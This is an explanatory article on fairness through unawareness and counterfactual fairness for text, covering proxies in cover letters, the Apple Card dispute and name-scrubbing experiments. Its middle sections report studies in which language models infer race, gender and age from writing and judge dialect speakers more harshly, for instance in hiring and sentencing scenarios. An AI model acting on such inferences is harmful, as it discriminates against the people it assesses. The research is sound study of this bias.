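# Fairness through unawareness and counterfactual fairness for unstructured text

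## Fairness through unawareness: definition, reasons for use and basic terms

Fairness through unawareness counts an automated decision as fair if the system does not take a person's race, gender or similar characteristic as an explicit input. Counterfactual fairness, the main causal alternative, requires that the output for a person have the same distribution as it would if that person's race or gender had been different. Both ideas grew out of work on tabular data and are harder to apply to text.

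An employer might train a model on past applications to predict which candidates its managers will invite to interview, first deleting the gender field from every record so that the model's only input is the cover letter. The letters can still indicate gender. One applicant might write that she captained the women's rowing team, another that she is returning from maternity leave, and a third might sign as Thomas. If the managers favoured men in the past, these details help predict their decisions, and training will attach weight to them. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool in 2017 over a similar fault. *Apple Card algorithm sparks gender bias allegations against Goldman Sachs* (Telford, 2019) reports that male candidates predominated and that the tool marked down résumés that included the word "women's" and candidates who had attended women's colleges, which a tool can do without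 a gender field.

### What the rule requires

A protected attribute, written A, is a characteristic on which decisions should not unfairly depend. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) lists those that US federal law covers, including age, disability, national origin, race, religion and sex. A proxy is another feature that is statistically related to the protected attribute, so a model can use it as a stand-in. A postcode can be a proxy for race, and the word "women's" is one for gender.

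Unawareness began as a rule for structured data, meaning data arranged in columns with one variable in each. A lender can remove gender from a table of age, gender and credit score by deleting one column, and an auditor can check that the column is gone. Prose, images and sound are unstructured data, which have no such column to delete.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition: an algorithm is fair so long as it does not explicitly use the protected attributes A, such as gender, to reach its decision. Any mapping from a person's other observable attributes X to an output qualifies if it excludes A. The definition places no condition on how the mapping behaves, so a model that worked out every applicant's gender from X and rejected all the women would pass.

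For language models, Gallegos and colleagues restate the rule as an equation, M(X) = M(X∖A), where M is the model, X is a text, and X∖A is the same text with all social group identifiers removed. Although it has the same name, this condition differs from Kusner and colleagues' version, which restricts the model's inputs and can be checked from a list of them. Checking the equation requires running the model on both texts and comparing the outputs. A model that takes in the word "she" can still satisfy the equation, provided the word never changes the output.

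X∖A is hard to define for a letter. Pronouns are clearly identifiers, but it is less clear whether the rowing team, the maternity leave or the name Thomas should count. If the employer deletes only a short list of words, both sides of the equation still contain all the other clues. The two outputs may then match for the wrong reason, because the model can infer gender so well from the rest of the letter that losing a pronoun makes no difference. If the employer deletes everything that hints at gender, little of the letter may be left.

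Even a plainly stated attribute can be hard to remove. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, imagine a sentence in which Alice, who grew up in Portugal, has an easy time on a trip to South America. Deleting "Portugal" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and replacing it with "a country" removes the hint that Alice went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. They conclude that unawareness is impossible for large language models, partly because sensitive attributes pervade the training text and partly because developers publish too little about that text for outsiders to verify what it contains. The first reason applies to any model that takes in ordinary writing, but the second has less force for the employer above, who chose the training letters and can inspect them.

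### From "blindness" to process fairness

The rule is attractive because it is easy to apply and understand, and because it loosely resembles a blind audition, in which an orchestra hears candidates play from behind a screen. The screen hides nearly everything about a musician except the playing, whereas deleting a field hides only one fact and leaves the whole letter visible.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011; conference version 2012) made an early objection to fairness through unawareness in *Fairness Through Awareness*, where they called it "fairness through blindness". In an appendix headed "Catalog of Evils", they listed a practice that defeats it, discrimination based on redundant encoding, in which a decision-maker replaces an explicit test for group membership with another test that is equivalent in practice. Such an encoding can do harm even if nobody knows it exists. The familiar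 example is redlining, the refusal of financial services to whole neighbourhoods. Their newer example was advertising based on months or years of online activity, where group membership may be "embedded holographically" in the history. They wrote that deleting the Facebook fields for sex and for "interested in men/women" almost surely does not hide homosexuality, and cited an informal study that had predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends.

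Dwork and colleagues instead proposed measuring how similar two people are for the task at hand, written d(x, y). A fair classifier M must then satisfy D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), where D is the distance between the two people's probabilities of each outcome. Applicants who are nearly alike in the relevant respects must therefore have nearly the same chances. The "awareness" in the paper's title refers to what goes into d, since comparing people from different groups may take human judgement and knowledge of the field. Dwork and colleagues conceded that justifying such a measure was among the most challenging parts of the framework, and it is hard to say who would supply one for a pair of cover letters.

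Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues were more sympathetic to unawareness in *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (2016). Earlier work had judged fairness by outcomes, but they argued that people also hold moral views about which facts a decision may rest on. They defined a classifier's process fairness as the share of people who consider every one of its inputs fair to use. To measure it, they asked 100 US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, about nine features that might help predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Of these workers, 95% thought it fair to use the number of prior offences, 26% thought it fair to use gender, and 21% thought it fair to use race.

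Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then trained a classifier on each of the 512 possible subsets of the nine features. The most accurate was right 68.1% of the time, but only 12% of respondents accepted all its inputs. A classifier that used only prior offences was right 63.0% of the time, compared with 55.6% for one with no features, and 95% of respondents accepted its input. Leaving attributes out therefore has some public support, though in this study it lowered accuracy by about five points. That support is conditional, since 42% of respondents called using race fair when told it would make the predictions more accurate, twice as many as before. The sample was also small and 84% white, which matters for a question about race and criminal justice. The method requires a list of separate features that people can approve or reject one at a time, and a cover letter has no such list.

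### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the Apple Card

US discrimination law gives organisations a more practical reason to leave out protected attributes. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes the two categories of discrimination that apply to lending. Disparate treatment is the intentional use of a prohibited classification, such as sex, in a decision. Disparate impact arises when a policy that is neutral on its face produces unequal outcomes for members of a protected class. Leaving the attribute out helps a lender answer a claim of disparate treatment, but offers no particular defence against a claim of disparate impact.

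*Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) says that the legal benefit of unawareness is avoiding the "appearance" of disparate treatment. The paper also notes that critics liken the approach to colour-blindness, which they regard as a racist ideology. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) cites a technical objection from Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova, who argued in 2018 that explicitly treating groups differently reduces disparate impact more effectively than indirect methods do. If they are right, a lender may have to consider the protected attribute to even out the results.

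In November 2019, Goldman Sachs publicly cited unawareness to defend the Apple Card, which it underwrote, against accusations of gender bias. The software developer David Heinemeier Hansson had complained on Twitter that the card offered him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a tenfold gap in his own household. The bank replied that it did not make decisions based on factors like gender and that "we do not know your gender or marital status" during the application, according to a statement reproduced in iMore's *Goldman Sachs will re-evaluate Apple Card credit limits after gender bias accusation*.

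That answers an accusation of disparate treatment, but Hansson's complaint was about the result. According to 9to5Mac, the bank explained the gaps by saying that some applicants had a limited credit history of their own because their existing cards were supplemental ones on a spouse's account. If wives hold such cards more often than husbands, a limited credit history is a proxy for gender, and a model can use it without any gender field.

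The New York regulator examined the bank's underwriting data for nearly 400,000 applicants in the state and found neither disparate treatment nor disparate impact. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. That finding clears the bank of the legal charge and deserves more weight than the tweets. But it does not show whether the credit characteristics themselves contain information about gender, because the comparison holds them fixed. The regulator wrote in the same report that variables such as income and credit history often reflect a long history of racial and gender discrimination.

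Federal law has since moved towards the bank's line of defence. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer credit, amended its rules to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact, effective 21 July. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already turned its supervision towards direct evidence of intentional discrimination, and a lender whose model never receives the attribute is unlikely to produce much evidence of that kind. The change may not last, since the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued to overturn it on 29 October, as reported in Rouzer's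 *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts this as the second such case.

### Author, subject and reader

A text may involve several people, unlike a credit application, which concerns one, so "the protected attribute" is ambiguous until someone specifies whose it is. It may belong to the author, the subject or the reader. The author's attribute can show in dialect, spelling or choice of topic. The subject is the person the text describes. The reader, or user, is the person who receives the output, such as someone who mentions their religion when asking a chatbot to recommend a film.

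The author and the subject of a text can be different people. A cover letter is about its author, but a male professor may write a letter of reference for a female student. An employer that changes every "she" to "they" in that letter removes information about the student's gender but not the professor's. The equation M(X) = M(X∖A) also doesn't fully account for authors. Gallegos and colleagues build their notation around inputs that mention a social group, which suits subjects and users who describe themselves. If an author never mentions a group, there is nothing to remove, even though the author's own group may still affect the output. For example, the same survey cites findings that toxicity detectors wrongly flag tweets in African-American English more often than tweets in Standard American English.

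### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Unawareness restricts a model's inputs, while the most common alternatives, called group criteria, compare its outputs across groups. Demographic parity requires that favourable outputs be equally common in each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), where Ŷ is the model's output and A is coded as 0 or 1. Equalized odds also uses the true outcome, here whether the applicant is qualified. It requires each group to have the same true positive rate (the share of qualified people the model shortlists) and the same false positive rate (the share of unqualified people it shortlists).

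Suppose the hiring model scores 100 men and 100 women, with these invented results:

| Group | Qualified | Of these, shortlisted | Unqualified | Of these, shortlisted | Shortlisted in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 | 48 (80%) | 40 | 4 (10%) | 52% |
| Women | 40 | 32 (80%) | 60 | 6 (10%) | 38% |

Equalized odds holds, since the rates of 80% and 10% are the same for both groups. Demographic parity fails by 14 percentage points. With these applicants, a model can meet both criteria only by shortlisting qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make it useless. The choice between the criteria depends largely on how far one trusts the "Qualified" column. If it records the opinions of managers who undervalued women, a model that satisfies equalized odds will repeat their error. Demographic parity ignores that column, so an employer could satisfy it by picking the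 best tenth of one group and the worst tenth of the other, as Kilbertus (2021) points out in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*.

Unawareness guarantees neither criterion. It can also make both harder to check, because calculating any figure in the table requires knowing who is a man and who is a woman.

### Causal graphs

Group criteria describe how outputs and attributes are associated, but not how the attribute affects the output. Researchers represent these effects with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. For example, one arrow may run from gender to the wording of the letter, and another from the wording to the model's score. A chain of arrows like this is called a path. The descendants of a variable are all the variables it influences, directly or through others, so wording and score are both descendants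 of gender. The word limit on the application form also affects the wording, but it is a non-descendant of gender because gender does not influence it.

If the employer had kept the gender field, the graph would also have an arrow directly from gender to score. Unawareness removes that arrow but leaves the path through the wording.

Removing the direct arrow by leaving the attribute out can even introduce unfairness that did not exist before. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than others and have no more accidents. An insurer that follows unawareness and sets prices by car colour alone will overcharge people of that race. If the insurer puts both race and colour into a linear model, the overcharge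 disappears, because the model can subtract the part of the preference for red that is associated with race and keep the part associated with aggressive driving.

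## How free-form text reveals a protected attribute

A cover letter can contain hundreds of proxies for a protected attribute, while the insurer in the red-car example had only one to consider. They range from an outright statement of the writer's religion to punctuation habits that no employer would think to check.

### Channels of leakage

Text reveals a protected attribute most directly through identity terms, which are words that name a group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "woman". People often apply these words to themselves, as in "speaking as a single mother". *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied 1.24 million messages that people had sent to ChatGPT and later donated to research. Of these messages, 34.5% contained some kind of personal information, and the median user had disclosed some within the first 14% of their history.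 A filter based on a word list can catch identity terms, but it can't distinguish whom they describe. For example, it would flag "Muslim" when a nurse writes about caring for elderly Muslim patients, even though the word describes her patients' religion rather than hers.

Names are often nearly as informative. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, gave language models names from voter files in Florida and North Carolina, where voters had reported their own race. The models identified race correctly up to 84.7% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the standard statistical method, which combines a surname with the person's location.

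How much grammatical gender reveals depends on the language. English marks gender mainly in third-person pronouns, so it shows in a letter of reference but seldom in a cover letter, whose author writes "I". A Spanish applicant who writes "delighted" has to choose between the masculine "encantado" and the feminine "encantada". German job titles usually have a male and a female form, and Anthis and colleagues note that neutral wording in such languages may require entirely new vocabulary. Even neutral wording may not be enough, since *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender remained strongly recoverable from German résumés after the gendered forms were removed.

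Relationships and life events reveal attributes less directly. A mention of grandchildren suggests an older writer, and a bar mitzvah suggests a Jewish man. "My husband" usually points to a woman, but in a letter signed "Thomas" it points to a gay man, so the same phrase can reveal gender in one letter and sexual orientation in another.

Activities and affiliations can reveal a protected attribute, as with the women's rowing team, a historically Black sorority or volunteer work at a Sikh temple. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), models inferred gender from anonymised résumés mainly through leisure and extracurricular items. Local knowledge can reveal where a writer lives. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes a commuter who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make that manoeuvre. A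 reference to A-levels or the Abitur can similarly point to national origin, which, unlike a city, is a protected attribute.

The language someone writes in and the languages they mention can both hint at their ethnicity. For example, an applicant in Germany who lists fluent Turkish gives a strong hint about theirs.

Dialect shows in grammar and spelling even when the content is neutral. A speaker of African American English may write "I be so happy when I wake up" where Standard American English has "I am so happy". The "be" marks a habitual state. Deleting it would damage the sentence and leave every other feature of the dialect in place.

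Writing style (sentence length, formality, punctuation and the frequency of common words) is the weakest signal of a protected attribute. Anthis and colleagues cite research from 2014 which found that people of lower social status use first-person pronouns more. A reader can't infer status from a single "I", but a long text contains many small words, and their frequency can give some indication.

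### How weak cues add up

Suppose an employer receives equal numbers of letters from men and women, and that some harmless habit, such as using an exclamation mark, appears in 55% of the women's letters and 45% of the men's. Someone who guesses gender from this cue alone will be right 55% of the time. Now suppose there are n such cues, occurring independently within each gender. Each cue present multiplies the odds that the writer is a woman by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each cue absent divides them by the same number. The odds therefore depend only on how many cues are present, and the best rule is to guess "woman" if more than half are.

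Let S be the number of cues in a woman's letter. Its mean is 0.55n and its variance is n × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475n, so its standard deviation is about 0.4975√n. The guess is correct if S exceeds n/2, which lies 0.05n below the mean. Measured in standard deviations, that distance is

0.05n / 0.4975√n ≈ 0.1005√n.

A sum of many independent cues is approximately normal, so the chance of a correct guess is about Φ(0.1005√n), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. By symmetry, the result is the same for men. The guess is right about 84% of the time with 100 cues and about 98% of the time with 400. Accuracy rises because the gap between the means grows in proportion to n, while the standard deviation grows only with √n.

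Real cues are rarely independent. Someone who mentions football once will probably mention it again, and the second mention adds little. If every pair of cues has the same correlation ρ within each gender, the variance of S grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Counting n correlated cues is then only as good as counting n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that can never exceed 1/ρ. Even tiny correlations matter:

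| Number of cues | Independent | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 69% | 67% | 63% |
| 100 | 84% | 76% | 66% |
| 400 | 98% | 82% | 67% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 84% | 67% |

So the independent case is an upper limit for a guesser who only counts cues and treats them all as equal. But a capable model can give "maternity leave" far more weight than an exclamation mark, and it can use combinations of cues, as with the husband in Thomas's letter.

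### How well language models infer attributes

The calculation also assumes that the guesser knows which group each cue favours. Earlier systems for profiling authors had to learn this from labelled examples, usually for one or two attributes at a time. Staab and colleagues showed that general-purpose language models could profile authors without special training.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) used a sample of 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016. Labelling the profiles by hand for eight attributes took about 112 hours. Nine models then guessed the attributes from the comments. GPT-4 was the most accurate. Its first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Its accuracy was 97.8% for sex, 92.7% for place of birth, 78.3% for age and 62.5% for income. Accuracy rose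 with model size, from 51% for the smallest Llama 2 model to 66% for the largest.

These figures measure agreement with human readers, because nobody asked the Reddit users about themselves. The researchers also chose forums likely to contain personal details, and scored the models only on labels they were fairly certain of. GPT-4's 85.5% is therefore its success rate on text from which a careful person could also infer the attribute, and is weak evidence of how it would do on an average page of text.

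Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser that removed places, names, organisations, dates and ages. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to about 55%. Across the attributes they tested, accuracy on the labels humans had found easiest, where the text more or less states the answer, fell from 85.0% to 43.9%. On the hardest labels, it fell only from 69.2% to 61.5%, though there were fewer than 25 such labels. The tool removed explicit statements but left indirect clues such as the hook turn.

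Zaman and Garimella had better ground truth, because their 1,057 ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan reported their own age, gender and country. They dropped every message in which a user explicitly stated a demographic fact and asked Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from 2024, to guess all three attributes from the rest. They scored the guesses by weighted F1, which combines the share of each group's members the model finds with the share of its guesses that are right, where 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Country was probably the easiest, since anyone in this sample who writes in Portuguese is almost certainly Brazilian. The first 5% of a user's history contained most of the signal for gender and country, as one would expect if later messages mostly repeat the same cues.

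Llama misclassified half of the women as men. It also misclassified about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis, often as American or British, and did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of its explanations and found that it tended to label users as male if they discussed technology, Western if they were good at it, American if they wrote fluent English, and young if their interests were up to date. A female programmer in Lahore is therefore fairly safe from exposure, but a system that acts on such guesses will base its treatment of her on the wrong gender or nationality.

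Other work also found uneven results. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), four models guessed candidates' gender and racial or ethnic group from constructed job applications. They named the intended gender in 97.8% of answers. They named the intended group in at least 98.5% of answers for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates, but in only 48.2% for Native American candidates and 7.7% for White candidates. They usually answered that they could not tell when the candidate was White, so being White worked as an unmarked default. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a small case study, tested six frontier models on texts that break the usual link between formal writing and age. The models misjudged who wrote what and expressed misplaced confidence. The paper also cites an audit by Wyss and Overdorf (2025) of models that match social-media posts to their authors.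 When the true author was missing from the list of candidates, the models tended to pick someone from the same demographic group.

### Dialect and the judgements it prompts

A model may infer that a writer is Black and still treat the writer like anyone else. To test whether it does, an experimenter can keep the content of a text fixed and change only the dialect. Sociolinguists have long done this with human listeners in "matched guise" experiments, where people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' character.

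Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the method to language models. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into Standard American English, and placed them in prompts such as "a person who says t tends to be", where t is the tweet. They then recorded the probability that the model gave to each of a list of adjectives. An adjective x is associated with the dialect to the extent that the average of

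log [ P(x | African American English version) / P(x | standard version) ]

over all the pairs is above zero. No prompt mentioned race. The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and repeated the tests with unpaired tweets, whose topics differ as they would in real life. The two sets of results were similar, and the published figures combine them.

The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports that GPT-4 most strongly associated speakers of African American English with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When asked explicitly about African Americans, it favoured "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Training with human feedback seems to explain part of this gap. GPT-3.5, which had such training, gave far more favourable answers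 about African Americans than its predecessor GPT-3, but its associations with the dialect were not significantly better.

Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models to make decisions about speakers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and speakers of standard American English with jobs such as professor or economist. In imaginary trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard American English. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard American English.

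The gaps of 6.6 and 4.9 percentage points don't predict what would happen in practice, because no court decides a case on one tweet. The job result is also weaker than it sounds, because an occupation's association with the dialect accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige. Still, there is good evidence that the dialect itself caused the differences. Comparisons with texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors ruled out a general bias against non-standard writing. Single features such as "finna" (about to) or "ain't" were enough to produce the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features produced stronger ones.

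In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues reused the 2,019 pairs to test newer models. They had Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models rated one tweet at a time, the standard version got better ratings on nearly every trait, but most of the differences were small to moderate. The gap was 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations for "articulation" and below 0.2 for "determination". When the models rated both versions together, the differences generally grew, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3, although the increase was not consistent in other versions of Llama. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants' letters against each other may therefore get more dialect bias than one who has it score each letter separately.

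The effect also appears outside American English. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, took 350 Wikipedia texts in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, and paired each with a standard German version. They showed ten models a writer of each kind and asked, for example, which of the two should visit a career-fair stall for psychiatrists and which a stall for farmworkers. On a scale where 0 means no pattern and 1 means that every decision follows the stereotype, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 for treating dialect writers as uneducated, equivalent to about 95 stereotyped decisions in 100. The score is so high partly because the model had to assign one writer to the farmworkers' stall, so even a slight preference could settle every case. In all 22 decision comparisons that showed a significant difference, larger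 models were more biased than smaller ones of the same family.

In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tried to separate race from prestige by adding two Nigerian varieties. Nigerian Standard English is the language of formal education, while many people look down on Nigerian Pidgin as broken English. Ten open-weight models completed prompts about a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. Compared with Standard American English, African American English made negative adjectives roughly 17% more likely and Pidgin 13% more likely, but Nigerian Standard English made them about 15% less likely, a pattern that race alone cannot explain.

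These effects are small, and swapping in trivial facts, such as whether the person likes red or blue, shifted the adjectives nearly as much. The result for Pidgin is especially hard to interpret because Pidgin also raised the probability of positive adjectives and made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely for a roommate. This suggests that the model handles Pidgin poorly as much as it suggests a settled stereotype. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them.

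Naming the group in the prompt had different effects in different studies, perhaps because some named a race and others named a dialect. Hofmann and colleagues found that models were much more positive about a group when the prompt named its race. Bui and colleagues found that naming the dialect usually made the bias worse, and Kondapally and colleagues found that it did so when models compared tweets side by side. Developers have worked hard to stop models from disparaging races and may have paid much less attention to dialects.

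### Presence, inference and use

Anthis and colleagues call unawareness impossible for language models mainly because such cues are pervasive. Removing the attribute would mean editing the training text, and that fails even for their sentence about Alice, an easy case because it names the country. The word "so" makes her Portuguese childhood the reason her trip to South America was easy, and no edit can remove her origin and keep that reason. An editor could write that Alice "grew up speaking Portuguese", which preserves the logic, but the language is itself a proxy for national origin.

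Implicit cues are even harder to remove, because an editor must first find them. Anthis and colleagues add that a developer would have to do this for every sensitive attribute at once, across an enormous corpus, and still leave enough information to train a useful model. They also raise the ethical problem that the people who wrote the text have not agreed to have their words changed.

The argument conflates three claims that need not all be true together: that the attribute is present in the text, that the model can infer it, and that the model's output depends on it.

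Presence is the best supported, but it does not show that unawareness is impossible in the standard sense. Kusner and colleagues' definition forbids only the explicit use of the attribute in reaching a decision. An employer meets it if the letters never state a gender, even if they mention a rowing team that hints at one. The rule is then easy to follow but achieves little, which is a different problem from being impossible to follow. Training on millions of sentences about women also gives a model information about what the word means, but not about whether a particular applicant is a woman. The impossibility argument is strongest for a general-purpose chatbot, whose developer controls neither what users reveal nor what they ask for.

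A model can fail to infer an attribute even when the text contains signs of it. Llama 3.3 missed every user over 44, though their histories surely contained some signs of age. Staab and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out people's attributes, but a model that can do this on request may not do it when summarising a letter.

What matters to the applicant is whether the model uses the protected attribute, and only a comparison of outputs can establish that. In *A Study of Implicit Ranking Unfairness in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and Llama 2 to rank news stories and job adverts for users with the same browsing history but different first names. Users with male names got more politics stories and more service jobs, while users with female names got more health and art stories and more medical jobs. For gender and race, the disparities were about two to four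 times as large when the prompt gave a name as when it stated the attribute outright. The experiments on dialect also test whether models use the attribute, although Anthis and colleagues object that a realistic change of group would alter more than the wording.

A model's scores can depend on a protected attribute even if the model never infers it. Bui and colleagues leave open whether a model connects a Bavarian text with Bavarians or reacts only to features of the text. Abdullah and Orji found that the language varieties their models predicted least well also tended to attract the most negative adjectives, which would fit a model that marks down unfamiliar text without identifying the writer's group. With only four varieties, this is just a hint. If that explanation is right, an employer could confirm that a model does not infer which applicants are Black and still find that it gives them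 lower scores.

Asking the model to describe a group can't replace comparing its outputs. GPT-4 called African Americans "brilliant" when the question named them, but "suspicious" when only their dialect indicated their race.

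## What removing names and identity words changes, and what it leaves

The usual response to these leaks is scrubbing, which means deleting or masking names, pronouns and other explicit identity words in a text. It is the closest equivalent to deleting the gender column from a table. Researchers judge scrubbing partly by how accurately a classifier or reader can infer the protected attribute from the remaining text (recoverability), and partly by whether decisions about the groups become more alike.

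### Predicting occupations from online biographies

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues ran an early large experiment on scrubbing in *Bias in Bios* (2019). They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that open with a name, "is a" and a job title, as in "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". This gave them 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. Such biographies are usually in the third person, so the researchers inferred from the pronouns whether each subject was a man or a woman.

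They then removed the opening sentence and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest, a task that matters to recruiters who search the web for candidates. The simplest classifier used a "bag of words", which records the words that appear but not their order. Another averaged the words' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. The most complex was a recurrent neural network, which processes the words in sequence and uses attention weights to set how much each word contributes to the prediction.

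The researchers trained each classifier once on the full text and once on scrubbed text. Scrubbing deleted the subject's first name and 11 other words: "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms".

With the full text, the bag-of-words classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data and 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a pool even more male than the profession. In other occupations too, the classifiers tended to miss people of whichever gender was in the minority. When De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated repeated rounds, with the people identified in one round becoming the candidates for the next, the imbalances grew.

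Scrubbing narrowed these gaps and left overall accuracy roughly unchanged. Some occupations still had very large gaps, however, and the gaps still tended to follow each occupation's gender balance:

| Classifier | Correlation of gap with women's share of the occupation, full text | Same correlation, scrubbed text | Predictions changed by swapping gender words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
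| Averaged embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

The correlations measure how closely the gaps follow the gender balance, not how large the gaps are. Halving every gap would leave the correlation unchanged, so its modest fall is a poor guide to how much scrubbing helped.

The last column comes from a separate test of the classifiers trained on full text. The researchers removed first names, swapped gender words for their opposites (such as "she" for "he") and counted how many predictions changed. Some of the changes fit stereotypes. Of the female rappers whom the bag-of-words classifier labelled correctly only after the swap, it had previously labelled 14.7% as models. Of the male paralegals it labelled correctly only after the swap, it had previously labelled 7.1% as attorneys.

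The swap test measures the influence of the gender words themselves, which is the part that scrubbing can remove. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguished this from what the classifier would predict if the person were of the other gender. Testing that would have required changing everything else in the biography that is related to gender.

### What the deleted words left behind

To measure how well gender could be recovered from scrubbed biographies, the researchers trained new classifiers to predict it. They used equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, so a classifier could not succeed just by knowing that most nurses are women. The bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the recurrent network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. By the earlier arithmetic for weak cues, about 16 to 22 independent cues, each as weak as the exclamation mark, could produce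 the same accuracy. These results probably underestimate how well gender can be recovered, since the models were simple and trained on 42,000 short texts.

The words that most helped the network predict gender were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". None was among the 11 deleted words, so a longer list would have reduced the leak. But De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted how strongly every word in the vocabulary was correlated with gender, and concluded that deleting all the correlated words would not be feasible.

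The network that predicted occupations seems to have used these substitutes. When the researchers trained it without pronouns and first names, it gave more attention to "women" in every occupation, with a smaller increase for "wife" and "husband". This evidence isn't conclusive, because a high attention weight doesn't prove that deleting the word would change the prediction. The network also attended to "women" in occupations that had no gender gap.

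De-Arteaga and colleagues then gave the network trained on scrubbed text some biographies that still contained "she". The network gave the word a large attention weight, although the word had never appeared in its training text. They attribute this to the embeddings, which carry information even about words absent from that text. An employer who scrubs the training letters but leaves the pronouns in new applications may therefore get little protection.

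A rough calculation shows why scrubbing would shrink the gaps without closing them. Women are 14.6% of the surgeons. If they are half of the physicians, whose biographies look similar, then learning that someone is a woman multiplies the odds that she is a surgeon rather than a physician by 0.146/0.5, or about 0.29. For a man, the multiplier is 0.854/0.5, or about 1.71. With otherwise identical biographies, the man's odds of being labelled a surgeon are therefore about 5.8 times the woman's.

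Now suppose that scrubbing leaves the classifier with only a guess at gender, which is right 68% of the time. The share of surgeons whose biographies look female is

0.146 × 0.68 + 0.854 × 0.32 ≈ 0.37,

compared with 0.5 for physicians. A female-looking biography now multiplies the odds by about 0.75 and a male-looking one by about 1.25, so the advantage falls from 5.8 to 1.7. A classifier trained purely for accuracy will use whatever advantage remains, because the guess at gender does help it to tell surgeons from physicians.

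### A defence of leaving the attribute out

In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness from the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) argue from theory and experiments that unawareness can reduce discrimination without necessarily reducing accuracy, whereas critics tend to stress what it leaves behind. Model multiplicity means that many different models can be about equally accurate on the same task while treating individuals differently. If one of them does not use gender, a developer may be able to choose it without losing accuracy. Höltgen and Oliver conclude that anyone who puts a protected attribute into a predictive model should clearly justify doing so.

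*Bias in Bios* supports them, since scrubbing there narrowed the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy. But scrubbing does not always help. For the insurer that priced by car colour, ignoring race made the result less fair. An employer can find out whether scrubbing helps by training the model with and without it and comparing the results for each group.

### Two tests of anonymised résumés

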